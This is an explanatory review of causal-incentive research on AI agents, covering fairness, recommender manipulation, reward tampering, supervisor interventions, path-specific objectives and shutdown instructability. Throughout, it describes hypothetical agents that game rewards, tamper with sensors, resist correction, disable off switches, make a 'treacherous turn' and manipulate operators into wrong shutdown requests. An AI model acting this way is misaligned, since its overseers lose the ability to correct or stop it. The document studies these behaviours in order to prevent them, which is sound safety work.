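Carey, Langlois and colleagues thought the 2019 definitions overstated an agent's incentives. By those definitions, a chess program has an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it has no way to bring that about. A pilot has an observation incentive for the aircraft's altitude, even if the altitude sensors are broken beyond repair. Neither fact helps much in predicting what the program or the pilot will do. In their 2020 paper, they therefore defined a control incentive, for variables the agent can influence with its actual decision, and a response incentive, for variables whose changes can affect that decision.

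In one example, a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects the results, so attendance can have a control incentive. The number of graduate students in the class also affects attendance, and it can have a response incentive because the lecturer knows it before deciding. Student illness has neither incentive, because the lecturer can't prevent it or know about it before deciding.

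These definitions rely on counterfactuals about particular cases, and probabilities are not enough to settle those. If half of all users click on a post whatever their opinions, that still leaves open whether one particular user who clicked would have done so with different opinions. The 2020 paper therefore used a structural causal influence model (SCIM), which gives each variable V other than the decision a fixed function:

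V = f_V(parents of V, ε_V).

The random noise term ε_V stands for everything the model leaves out. All the randomness in the model comes from these noise terms, which are independent of one another. Their values and the agent's policy together determine every other variable. A researcher can therefore keep the noise the same, change one variable and work out what would have been different. Philip Dawid proposed a less formal version of this model in 2002.

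A policy responds to X if setting X to some value x from outside would change the decision for some value ε of the noise. In symbols, D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε), where D_x is the decision after the intervention. The agent cannot revise its policy in reaction to the intervention. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to X. The graph permits a response incentive on X exactly when its minimal reduction has a directed path from X to the decision.

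The control incentive became the instrumental control incentive in 2021. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain it, in a 2023 post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. If changing the copy that acts through X would change the agent's utility, there is an instrumental control incentive on X. Formally, for every optimal policy π* there must be some alternative decision d, in some situation the agent might observe, such that

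E[U_{X_d} | observations] ≠ E[U | observations].

Here X_d is the value X would have had if the agent had chosen d, and U_{X_d} is what the utility would be if X took that value but the agent's actual decision stayed the same. The graph permits the incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. This test doesn't need the minimal reduction, because a path that starts at the only decision cannot pass through an information link into that decision.

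The completeness proof for this test constructs a model in which the decision is 0 or 1, each variable on the path copies the one before it, and every other variable is 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the best choice is 1. Giving X the value it would have had if the decision were 0 reduces the utility to 0, so the incentive is present.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues later summarised the four concepts as questions about an agent, which the table paraphrases.

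| Name since 2021 | Earlier name | Question | Test on the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Observation incentive (2019) | What does the agent want to know before deciding? | X is d-connected to a utility downstream of the decision, given the decision and the other observations |
| Response incentive | Response incentive (2020) | Which changes do optimal agents respond to? | Directed path from X to the decision in the minimal reduction |
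| Value of control | Intervention incentive (2019) | What does the agent want to control? | Directed path from X to a utility in the minimal reduction |
| Instrumental control incentive | Control incentive (2020) | What does the agent want to control and have the power to control? | Directed path from the decision through X to a utility |

### The grade predictor

Response incentives are directly useful for assessing fairness. Suppose a university trains a model to predict applicants' grades as accurately as possible. In Everitt, Carey and colleagues' diagram, an applicant's race affects which high school they attended, the school affects the quality of their education, and their education affects their university grade. Gender affects none of these. The model receives each applicant's school and gender but not their race.

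Gender is a nonrequisite observation, so the minimal reduction removes its link to the prediction. The reduction keeps the link from the school, so the path from race through the school to the prediction remains. The graph therefore permits a response incentive on race, even though race is not an input to the model, but not on gender, which is an input.

In 2017, Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed that a decision about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person's race or gender been different. They showed that a decision can violate this standard only if a directed path leads from the attribute to the decision. Here both race and gender have such a path, so a badly trained model could be unfair with respect to either. Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute exactly when the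 attribute has a response incentive. A model can therefore reach the highest possible accuracy without responding to gender, but it may have to respond to race.

The proposed remedy is to hide the school from the model, which cuts the only path from race to the prediction. In such a small diagram, this leaves the model with only the applicant's gender, which carries no information about grades, so the best it can do is predict the same grade for everyone.

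The university would have drawn the opposite conclusions from value of information. When the model is given an applicant's school, learning their race would not improve its predictions, so race has no value of information even though the predictions respond to it. When the school is withheld, knowing race would improve the predictions, but they no longer respond to it.

Yet in 2019 Everitt, Ortega and colleagues had used value of information as their test for discrimination. They discussed a well-known case at Berkeley, where the university admitted men at a higher rate than women because women applied to more competitive departments. They imagined two universities that take an applicant's choice of department into account. One wants the right number of students in each department, and the other secretly wants to favour one gender and uses the department as a proxy. Gender affects admission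 through the choice of department at both universities, so both graphs permit a response incentive on gender. But only the secretly biased university would gain from knowing an applicant's gender.

Carey, Langlois and colleagues suggested combining the tests, so that a set-up counts as giving an incentive for unfairness only if the attribute has both value of information and a response incentive. Under that rule, the grade predictor that sees schools would not count as having an incentive for unfairness, even though its predictions may respond to race. The right test depends on what fairness requires, which a diagram doesn't show.

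### The recommender

The main safety example is a recommender system rewarded for the number of clicks it gets. It chooses posts using a model of the user's original opinions. The posts can change those opinions, and the clicks depend on both the posts and the influenced opinions. The graph permits an instrumental control incentive on the influenced opinions because a directed path runs from the choice of posts through those opinions to the clicks.

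Suppose that all users start out moderate and that a moderate user clicks on half of the posts, whatever kind they are. Neutral posts leave opinions as they were. Polarising posts turn half of the users into people who click on 80 percent of posts. The expected click rate is 0.5 for neutral posts, and for polarising posts it is

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65.

The best policy is to show polarising posts. To apply the definition, we keep these posts but give users the opinions they would have had after neutral ones. The click rate then falls from 0.65 to 0.5, so the incentive is present, and the whole gain comes from changing people's opinions. If polarised users also clicked on only half of the posts, the diagram would be the same but there would be no incentive.

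The system would also gain if its users arrived with more extreme opinions, so the original opinions have value of control. But the system has no instrumental control incentive on them, because its choice of posts cannot change what people thought beforehand.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues propose training a separate model to predict clicks from the user's original opinions, then rewarding the system for the predicted clicks. This is an early example of what researchers later called a path-specific objective.

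| What the system's reward counts | Neutral posts | Polarising posts |
|---|---|---|
| Actual clicks | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Clicks predicted from original opinions | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Posts still affect opinions, but no path leads from the influenced opinions to the reward, so the instrumental control incentive is gone. The system still has a reason to choose posts that suit the user, since those get more predicted clicks. The predictions must leave out any effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions, so the paper suggests training the predictor to estimate how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own.

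With these figures, though, the redesign removes the system's reason to polarise its users but gives it no reason to avoid doing so.

### Armstrong and Gorman's objection

Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, argued that this kind of redesign can fail even when the diagram looks right. In their example, an AI system chooses opponents for players of a mobile game and tries to get them to spend money. It can match a new player with a stronger one who carries an expensive weapon. The new player loses, attributes the loss to the weapon and buys it. The designers try to prevent this by rewarding the system for what the player would have bought with their original ranking of the weapons, everything else being equal.

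In one version of the game, the choice is between a plain longsword and a flashy, expensive sword that the player initially knows is no better. Losing to either sword teaches the player that swords are useful, but losing to the flashy one also makes the player overrate it. With the player's original ranking of the swords restored, the system predicts that the player will buy the cheaper longsword after losing to either sword, so it gains nothing by choosing the opponent with the flashy one.

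In another version, the expensive weapon is a mace, which players use differently from a sword. A player who loses to a mace starts learning to fight with one, so the player's knowledge and ranking change together.

| Opponent's weapon | What the player learns | Player's ranking | What the player buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | How to use a sword | Equally good | Longsword |
| Mace | How to use a mace | Mace is better | Mace |
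| Mace, with the original ranking put back | How to use a mace | Equally good | Never observed |

The redesigned reward depends on the last row, which never occurs in the system's data. If the system has learned that players buy the weapon they rank higher, it predicts a longsword and the redesign works. But the data fit equally well with players buying the weapon they know how to use. A system that has learned this predicts a mace and goes on manipulating players. If a few unusual players do provide data for the last row, their choices may not show what other players would do. Armstrong and Gorman imagine, for example, an artist who ignores a weapon's power and buys the mace for its looks.

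In the comments, the incentives researchers called the post a great critique and agreed that an agent with no control incentive on a variable may still influence it as a side effect. They said the concept describes an agent's instrumental goals, the things it tries to control as a means to utility. To make this clear, they had added "instrumental" to the name in the version of the AAAI paper that Everitt, Carey and colleagues submitted on 2 February 2021. The critics replied that the danger went beyond side effects, because the agent could learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose.

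The critics are right about the behaviour, but the example doesn't contradict the theorem. When the system's predictions rely on the player's knowledge, a path runs from the choice of opponent through that knowledge to the reward. The graph therefore permits an instrumental control incentive on the knowledge, and because the knowledge and the ranking change together, the system steers both. Carey, Langlois and colleagues had warned in 2020 that the lack of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable can serve as its proxy, but the theorem doesn't help a designer find such proxies.

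One commenter proposed treating the player's knowledge like the ranking, so that the reward ignored changes in either. But each such step makes the system worse at raising sales, and the commenter noted that choosing opponents at random would achieve the same result more simply.

The same commenter gave an example in which the original redesign works. A recommender lines up five posts, and the user either clicks through to the next one or leaves. Users have a 50 percent chance of clicking on each cat post. They have only a 40 percent chance of clicking on a first panda post, but anyone who does becomes fond enough of pandas to click on all the rest. Five panda posts bring an expected 2 clicks, against about 0.97 for five cat posts. A system that uses the user's original opinions predicts only about 0.66 clicks for the pandas, so it shows cats. The commenter also warned that showing each user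 a single post, as the 2020 paper had suggested for training the predictor, would leave much less data to learn from.

### Impact incentives

Carey later defined impact incentives, which include side effects. An agent has an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy moves the variable more than a chosen distance from its value under some baseline policy, whether or not the change helps the agent.

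For example, suppose that moderate users click on 55 percent of polarising posts and 50 percent of neutral ones, even before their opinions change. The redesigned recommender's only optimal policy is then to show polarising posts, because their predicted click rate is higher. This policy makes half of its users more extreme. The recommender has no instrumental control incentive on opinions, but it does have an impact incentive compared with a baseline of neutral posts.

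An impact incentive on a variable is possible exactly when the graph has a directed path from the decision to the variable and a directed path from the decision to some utility node. These can be separate paths, so the test rules out much less than the one for instrumental control. If an agent can affect its utility at all, every other variable it can affect passes. The definition also misses influence that an agent may have because it is indifferent between policies. In the earlier version of the example, where both kinds of post had a predicted click rate of 0.5, showing neutral posts was one of the optimal policies. There was no impact incentive relative to that baseline, although the system might still have polarised its users.

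A designer can change the objective to penalize the agent for moving opinions away from their baseline. Carey points out that this creates an instrumental control incentive on opinions, because the agent gains by keeping them where they were. Such an incentive is therefore not always a fault.

Whether a variable is an instrumental goal or a side effect can also depend on how the diagram is drawn, even when the system and its behaviour stay the same. A Q-learning system, for example, estimates the reward each action will bring in each state and takes the action with the highest estimate. If the diagram treats the whole system as the agent and the actual reward as its utility, the next state lies on the path from the action to the reward and can have an instrumental control incentive. If the diagram treats only the part that picks the highest estimate as the agent, its utility is the estimate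 itself, and the next state becomes a side effect. Carey, who credits the example to Paul Christiano, concludes that this dependence on modelling choices needs more research.

### Agents that decide more than once

A diagram with one decision is enough for a classifier, or for an agent that settles its whole policy in advance, but many agents make a series of decisions. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe two ways to apply the single-decision results to such agents. A modeller can analyse one decision and assume that the policies for the others stay fixed. This is often unrealistic, because an agent that gains information or control at one point may change what it does at another. Or the modeller can treat the whole policy as one decision, but then the analysis no longer shows which decision an incentive belongs to.

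Carey uses a lock with two dials to show the problem, which is that the incentive at one decision depends on the policy at the other. The agent sets one dial after the other, and the lock opens only if both are at 9. If the agent has set the first dial to 9, it has an instrumental control incentive on the second. If it has set the first dial to 8, the second makes no difference. Carey therefore distinguishes four versions of each concept, in which the incentive exists under all policies for the other decisions, all optimal policies, at least one optimal policy, or at least one policy of any kind.

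The single-decision tests remain sound for all four versions of response, instrumental control and impact incentives. If a test fails after the modeller redraws every other decision as a chance node, none of the versions is possible. The tests remain complete only for the weakest version, which requires just one policy of any kind. Carey gives no complete tests for the other three versions.

*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives a complete test for the value of information about chance variables. The test applies to diagrams with a single agent, which may forget earlier observations and decisions only if they would no longer help it choose. These diagrams are called soluble because a modeller can solve them by starting with the last decision and working backwards.

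A diagram is insoluble if, for instance, two decisions affect the same utility and each lacks useful information about the other. The modeller then has no last decision to start from. In *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, Carey, Lee and Evans (2024) studied a proposed test that classifies an observation as useless if the graph meets several conditions. They proved that some of the conditions are necessary: if a graph fails one of them, the observation is useful in at least one model. Nobody has proved this for the remaining conditions, so the test may miss some observations that are useless in every model.

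When there are several agents, one of them can behave as if it had an incentive even though the graph lacks the path that the incentive requires. Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of actor-critic learning, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic scores them. The actor is trained to get high scores, and the critic is trained to predict the actual reward. No path runs from the state of the world to the actor's score, so by the single-agent test the actor has no instrumental control incentive on the state. It still behaves as if it were trying to control the state, because the critic adapts its scores to the rewards that the state brings.

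## Safety methods sorted by the causal link they cut

The redesigned recommender had no incentive to change its users' opinions, because no path to its new reward ran through those opinions. Everitt and co-authors applied the same reasoning to other safety methods. The framework comparison of June 2019 had compared whole proposals. In the later papers, they start from one kind of failure and find the path in the diagram that rewards the agent for it. They then identify which link in that path each method removes and what drawbacks that has.

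*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) did this for reward tampering, in which an agent gains reward by changing the process that produces it instead of doing the intended task. The paper appeared two months after the framework comparison, and the philosophy journal *Synthese* published a revised version in 2021. Most of the remedies it covers came from other researchers, who had developed them without causal diagrams. Everitt, Carey and colleagues observed in their 2021 progress report that the remedies nevertheless all work by cutting causal links.

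### Reward tampering

A reward process usually consists of a computer program, called the reward function, and sensors that supply its input. People can often correct the program too. An agent could interfere with any of these parts. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves, and a capable agent might use it to set its own score. A self-driving car might find a fault in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and then stop driving.

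The paper's main example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds there and no rocks. The reward at time t is

R_t = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in goal area).

Each Θ is either +1 or −1, and together they make up Θ_t, the reward function in use at time t. The designers intend +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the program starts out rewarding rocks instead. A user standing in the grid sets both values correctly if the agent visits. The agent can also step on two other tiles, each of which flips one value.

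With one rock and one diamond in the goal area, the intended function gives a reward of 0. If the agent has set the values of both rocks and diamonds to +1, it gets 2. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent therefore changes the values and collects everything. The designers want the agent to earn reward by changing the state of the grid, which is the path A1 → S2 → R2 in the diagram. Tampering with the values follows the path A1 → Θ_2 → R2.

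### Judging the future by today's reward function

Jürgen Schmidhuber encountered this problem in 2007 while designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code. His solution, current-reward-function optimization, is shown in one of the thirteen diagrams from 2019. At time k, the agent predicts future states and scores them all with its current reward function, maximising the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k) over future times t instead of the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t). This cuts the link from later reward functions to the reward, so the agent no longer gains by changing a later function to give higher rewards.

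The drawback is that the agent can behave inconsistently over time. An agent might push rocks into the goal area for several steps and then, after the user corrects it, push them out again to make room for diamonds. Safety depends on whether the agent takes such reversals into account when it plans.

If an agent that scores future states with its current reward function takes later changes to that function into account, it has a reason to prevent them. The later reward function determines the agent's later actions, which affect the states that the current function will score. This leaves the path A1 → Θ_2 → A2 → S3 → R3 intact. In the grid, the agent avoids both the user and the tiles and keeps collecting rocks. Stephen Omohundro had argued in 2008 that agents would generally protect their goals in this way.

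The alternative is an agent that plans as if its current reward function will govern all its later choices. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong used this idea in 2016 to make agents safe to interrupt. Planning this way cuts the link from Θ_2 to A2 inside the agent's planning, although the link still exists in the world. The agent has no reason to avoid the user or touch the tiles. In the grid, it passes the user, who corrects it, and collects diamonds.

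However, this agent has no incentive to learn what the user wants. It accepts a correction it happens to receive, but it would not make a detour to get one. It also won't protect its reward function from accidents, whereas the agent that plans for reversals would. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two agents depends on whether protection from accidents or openness to correction matters more.

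Both versions depend on the absence of certain causal arrows, a condition that a designer could easily overlook. The reward function must not affect the world directly. If other agents can read the function, for instance, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The function must also score only states of the world, not later versions of itself. For the agent that plans for reversals, the reward functions must also carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise, the agent might tamper with them to see how the user reacts.

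### Learning a reward function the agent cannot influence

A different approach has the agent learn the reward function in a way that prevents its actions from changing the expected result. In direct learning, which includes CIRL, the reward depends directly on the intended function Θ*, and user feedback is only evidence about Θ*. Every path from the feedback to the reward passes through the agent's later actions, so the agent can gain from the feedback only by making it more informative. In the grid, an agent that knows the user is trustworthy visits the user as soon as possible and then collects diamonds.

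The drawback of this approach is that the agent must infer a hidden variable, Θ*. The agent never observes Θ* or the rewards Θ* determines, so it can't learn from data how feedback relates to them. The designers have to specify that relationship. They often assume that people choose roughly rationally, but feedback that the agent has corrupted may not fit that assumption. If the designers get the relationship wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. The agent might also forcibly interrogate the user to get better information.

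The counterfactual version avoids part of the inference problem. The designers choose a harmless policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. The agent then works out which reward function the user would have given it under that policy, and maximises that function. As with the counterfactual oracle, the diagram has two copies of the world, and the reward function comes from the copy that the agent's real actions don't affect. The agent can learn from experience how users correct reward functions if that process works the same way in both copies. But it may ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under the harmless policy.

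Both forms of uninfluenceable learning can take a lot of computation, but they let the agent prepare for several reward functions it might have, which may make it more careful about side effects. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues also suggest combining the approaches. An agent could learn its reward function in one of these ways while planning as if nobody will change the learning process. It would then have no reason to stop people from replacing that process if it went wrong.

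### Rewarding beliefs instead of observations

None of these methods protects the sensors. In a second version of the grid, the agent sees only nearby tiles and can add fake diamonds to its view, as if taping small pictures to its camera lens. The reward function counts the diamonds in the latest view of the goal area, so the agent can get the maximum reward by filling that view with fake ones. The tampering path runs from the action, through how the camera works, to the observation and then to the reward.

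Bill Hibbard's 2012 remedy, which the progress report calls a model-based utility function, calculates the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. This removes the direct link from observation to reward. Observations still inform the beliefs, but an agent that knows it has taped a picture of a diamond to its lens doesn't believe it is seeing a real diamond.

The reward function now takes as input the agent's beliefs, which are strings of numbers in some internal format. Suppose an agent is 90 percent sure that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One version of its predictive model might write this belief as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version might write the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). The same reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed. This brings back the problem of inconsistency over time, so designers must again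 choose between an agent that protects its predictive model and one that ignores future changes to it. The agent's beliefs must also represent progress on the task, which the agent has reason to represent only if its observations sometimes reveal it.

| Method | Link it cuts | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Current reward function, planning for later changes | Later reward function → reward | Goals change over time, and the agent resists correction |
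| Current reward function, ignoring later changes | Also later reward function → later actions, in the agent's planning | Goals change over time, and the agent has no incentive to learn |
| Direct learning | Feedback → reward | The agent must infer a hidden variable from assumptions that designers supply |
| Counterfactual reward function | Actual reward function → reward | The agent must predict what would have happened, and may ignore real corrections |
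| Model-based utility function | Observation → reward | The reward function must interpret beliefs whose format can change |

The table makes it easier to see which methods can be combined. Under the paper's assumptions, an agent built with one method that protects the reward function and another that protects its input has no instrumental goal of tampering with either. The argument doesn't depend on how capable the agent is, whereas a clever enough agent might get past a lock or encryption. But the paper relies on diagrams and worked examples, without training any agents, and leaves open how to choose a good reward function. It also addresses only outer alignment, so a system that learned some other goal in training could still tamper.

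### Links that ordinary algorithms ignore

Some standard learning algorithms already ignore a causal link because of how they update their estimates, so designers don't always have to cut it deliberately. Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed this in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, which considers a supervisor who sometimes replaces an agent's action with another, for example to keep a car on the road. The paper adds to the usual Markov decision process a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a actually happens in state s when the agent's policy is π.

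An agent could respond badly to such a supervisor by steering towards situations with less supervision (for instance, by disabling an off switch) or by shaping its policy to look acceptable. Both responses require the agent's training to account for how P_A affects what happens.

Evolution strategies do take account of it. They try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most reward, whatever the reason. Q-learning and SARSA instead keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step they move the estimate towards

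R + γ Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and γ is a discount on later rewards. The algorithms differ in the next action, a′, that they put into this formula.

Q-learning updates its value estimates using the action with the highest estimate, as if the agent could certainly take it. Virtual SARSA, as Langlois and Everitt call it, uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy. Neither formula includes the supervisor's future interventions. Langlois and Everitt prove that both algorithms converge to the values that would be correct without a supervisor, provided that training keeps visiting every combination of state and action. Empirical SARSA uses the action that was taken after any intervention. Its estimates therefore account for interventions at later steps, but not for an intervention on the action being chosen.

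Jan Leike and colleagues found in 2017 that Q-learning ignored such modifications but SARSA didn't. They suspected this was because SARSA is "on-policy", meaning it learns the value of the policy it is following. But Virtual SARSA is also on-policy and behaves like Q-learning, so being on-policy doesn't explain the difference.

To test the theory, Langlois and Everitt built an environment in which an agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. One time in ten, it ends up in the other place. In either place, it can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward function. Completing the task honestly gives a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw gives 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Whenever the agent reaches reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor makes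 the agent abort, which gives a reward of −3.

They trained each algorithm 100 times, and it learned the same policy every time. The last column of the table follows from the payoffs.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual SARSA | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical SARSA | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
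| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| What the supervisor wants | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

The evolution strategy learned to behave well in simulation, which let it cheat in reality. Nick Bostrom had called this kind of behaviour a "treacherous turn". Q-learning and virtual SARSA began with the honest policy because of the order in which the program broke ties, then switched to one that the supervisor stopped almost every time. Langlois and Everitt argue that these two agents are still preferable to the evolution strategy, because their open cheating shows the supervisor that the reward function is flawed.

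Langlois and Everitt also used two gridworlds designed by Leike and colleagues. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first presses a button that disables the off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky is in the agent's path. Drinking it earns a small reward, but from then on a random move replaces the agent's own 90 percent of the time. Langlois and Everitt shrank the whisky grid to four squares by two and biased the random moves away from the goal, to make the problem easier to learn.

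Q-learning and virtual SARSA left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while empirical SARSA and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. Ignoring interventions is safe when they come from a supervisor and harmful when they come from damage the agent does to itself. None of these algorithms can distinguish the two cases, but a designer sometimes can. If Q-learning records the move the agent chose instead of the one that happened, it treats drunkenness as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky.

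These environments are tiny, and the proofs cover algorithms that store a separate estimate for every state and action. The researchers also tested REINFORCE, which adjusts a policy directly to raise reward. It behaved differently from all the other algorithms, and the researchers left the explanation to future work. This gap is significant because developers commonly use relatives of REINFORCE to train language models.

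### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives a general method for cutting causal links. The designer divides the state into a robust part S, which the agent may use freely, and a delicate part Z, which it should not use as a means to reward. Delicate state is both subtle (it is hard to specify a reward for) and manipulable (deliberately influencing it can easily do harm).

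A person's political views are an example of subtle state. A designer may have no defensible way to rank them in a reward function, yet a system that gains by changing them could do damage. State can also be subtle because the law forbids deliberately influencing it, as with the market price of an asset, or because the designer cannot enforce a reward, as when the agent can alter the program that would penalize it.

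The recipe scores each action a by the utility

U_{π, a, Z_ā}.

Here ā is a default action, Z_ā is the value the delicate state would have had after the default, and π is the policy the agent expects to follow later. The rest of the world responds to the actual action a. The agent is therefore not rewarded for its action's effect on the delicate state. In the diagram, the designer removes the arrows into Z from the agent's action and the robust state. No path then runs from the action through Z to the reward, so the graphical test rules out an instrumental control incentive on Z.

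Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates its plans as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so it takes the long way.

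The agent still reacts to changes it didn't seek, so if the person is already in the river, it takes the short way. In one test the agent made a random move 10 percent of the time, so it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the clear path. Its average reward was 1.43. If a designer could have written a perfect reward function, with a penalty of 11 for pushing, the ordinary agent would have scored −1 on it and this agent 0.9.

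Several earlier methods are special cases. The recommender that predicts clicks from users' original opinions holds the delicate state at its starting value, and current-reward-function optimization does the same with the reward function. The counterfactual reward function instead uses the value that a default policy would have produced. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as the most principled choice, but it requires a good simulation of that policy's effects. Without one, a designer can guess how the delicate state would drift on its own.

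When an agent acts over many steps, no experiment can measure the score without further assumptions. Suppose a good recommendation makes a user more loyal, and loyal users see more articles, which change their tastes. The objective should count clicks that come from loyalty but ignore the effect of loyalty on tastes. A programmer can calculate this in a simulation by treating the user as more loyal when counting clicks but not when working out tastes, but nobody can observe a real user in both states at once.

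Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a simulated recommender that David Krueger and colleagues had built, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who clicked became more loyal and visited more often, and all users became more interested in whatever the system showed them. A small neural network learned to predict which articles each user would click on. Every ten steps, an outer process replaced the worst-performing systems with copies of the best, which rewarded systems whose users had become more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust, and changed the outer process's score so that changes in users' preferences no longer counted toward it.

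They ran the simulation for 2,000 steps with 100 different random seeds and tried three ways of estimating the natural course of preferences. All three reduced the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training, and the default-policy version did slightly better than the others. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed about as fast as before, and training took less than 15 percent longer. The method Krueger's group had proposed, which moves systems between groups of users, slowed the drift at first but led to more of it by the end.

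Users' preferences still drifted in every version. Even a system that recommended articles at random changed them, because users grew to like whatever they saw. An accurate system changed them faster by repeatedly showing people the same topics. Because an agent may cause an effect even while ignoring it, Farquhar and colleagues add a third condition, stability, which means that influence without a motive is unlikely to do harm. They compare a delicate but stable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but survives clumsy handling.

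Stability is a strong assumption. It fails if the posts that users already prefer are also the ones that polarise them, as in the earlier example of an impact incentive. This is close to the problem Armstrong and Gorman had raised. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political views may be fairly stable, since people already withstand influences from many directions, but they know of no way to prove it. They point out that the earlier methods depend on the same assumption without stating it. Carey later wrote that it remains an open question when such variables are robust enough, in recommenders and in the other cases where researchers have proposed this remedy.

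### Shutdown instructability

Cutting a link makes an agent indifferent to something, but people who want to be able to switch an agent off need more than its indifference. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues called an agent "corrigible" if it tolerates or helps with correction, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, and preserves their ability to shut it down. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines a version of this idea for a single shutdown request.

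Their example is a highly capable chatbot whose developers trained it to keep people talking. It acts, the person decides whether to ask it to stop, and it then responds. The diagram has the path

D1 → H → D2 → S → U.

D1 is the chatbot's behaviour before the shutdown request, and D2 is its response to the request. H = 0 means the person asks for shutdown, S = 0 means the system and any helpers it has created actually shut down, and U is the person's utility.

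The obvious harmful link is D1 → H, since a chatbot that gains from conversation may talk people out of leaving. A method called causal indifference cuts it. The agent maximises

E[R_N | do(H = 1)] + E[R_S | do(H = 0)],

where R_N is the reward for its normal task, R_S is a reward for shutting down, and "do" means setting the request from outside. The agent prepares for both requests but gains nothing by making either more likely. An older method, utility indifference, pays the agent a compensating reward if someone asks it to shut down. It also removes the incentive to influence the request, but the agent doesn't prepare for shutdown and might build helpers that keep running.

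Carey and Everitt give an example in which both methods fail. Half the time, the operator would prefer the agent to shut down, but if the agent manipulates the operator, some of those shutdown requests are never made. The agent's objective leaves out this effect, which removes its incentive to influence the request. But manipulation also brings the agent reward in another way, so it manipulates the operator anyway, then obeys whatever request it receives. The operator loses control and gets an average utility of −1/4, which is worse than if the agent had shut down.

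Carey and Everitt therefore define control by how the agent and the person behave. An agent is shutdown instructable if its policy π meets three conditions.

- Obedience: P^π(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. Whenever the person asks for shutdown, it happens.
- Vigilance: if E^π[U | what the person knows] < E^π[U_{S=0} | what the person knows], then H = 0. The person asks for shutdown whenever they would expect to be better off with it. The agent must ensure that this holds with probability 1.
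- Caution: E^π[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0. Shutting the agent down would not leave the person below a neutral level of utility, which the definition sets at 0.

Here U_{S=0} is the utility the person would have if the agent shut down. Without caution, an agent could always obey a vigilant person and still leave them worse off than if they had never had it. For example, it could make itself so indispensable that switching it off would lower the person's utility by 10, while leaving it on would lower it by only 5, so the person would leave it running.

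An agent that meets all three conditions cannot have a negative expected effect on the person, and the proof is short. In situations where shutdown would be better, a vigilant person asks for it and an obedient agent complies, so the person's utility is the same as under shutdown. In all other situations, leaving the agent on is at least as good as shutting it down. Averaging over both gives

E^π[U] ≥ E^π[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0.

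A graph cannot establish any of these conditions. Obedience requires a path from the request to shutdown, but the same path exists for an agent that does the opposite of what people ask. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates each user into making the wrong request and then disobeys that request. The chatbot shuts down exactly when the user would really have wanted it to, and its diagram has the same arrows as the diagram for a chatbot that respects and obeys people. If the user comes to care only about being obeyed, the manipulative chatbot gives them a utility of −1, compared with 0 for shutting down.

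Vigilance depends on whether the person makes the right request given what the agent has told them, so it doesn't correspond to a missing path either. If the agent had no influence on the request, it couldn't deceive the person, but it also couldn't warn them about its plans. Caution compares an expected utility with zero, which the arrows can't show because they have no numerical values. Carey's thesis cites these conditions as cases where safety depends on exactly how one variable responds to another, which the graphical tests don't measure.

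The conditions are strict because if an agent disobeys or misleads people even occasionally, the lapse could be arbitrarily harmful under some set of values. Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to non-obstruction, a property Alexander Turner proposed in 2020. Non-obstruction means that the person would do at least as well as under shutdown even if their values and behaviour changed, provided that the change didn't make them less vigilant.

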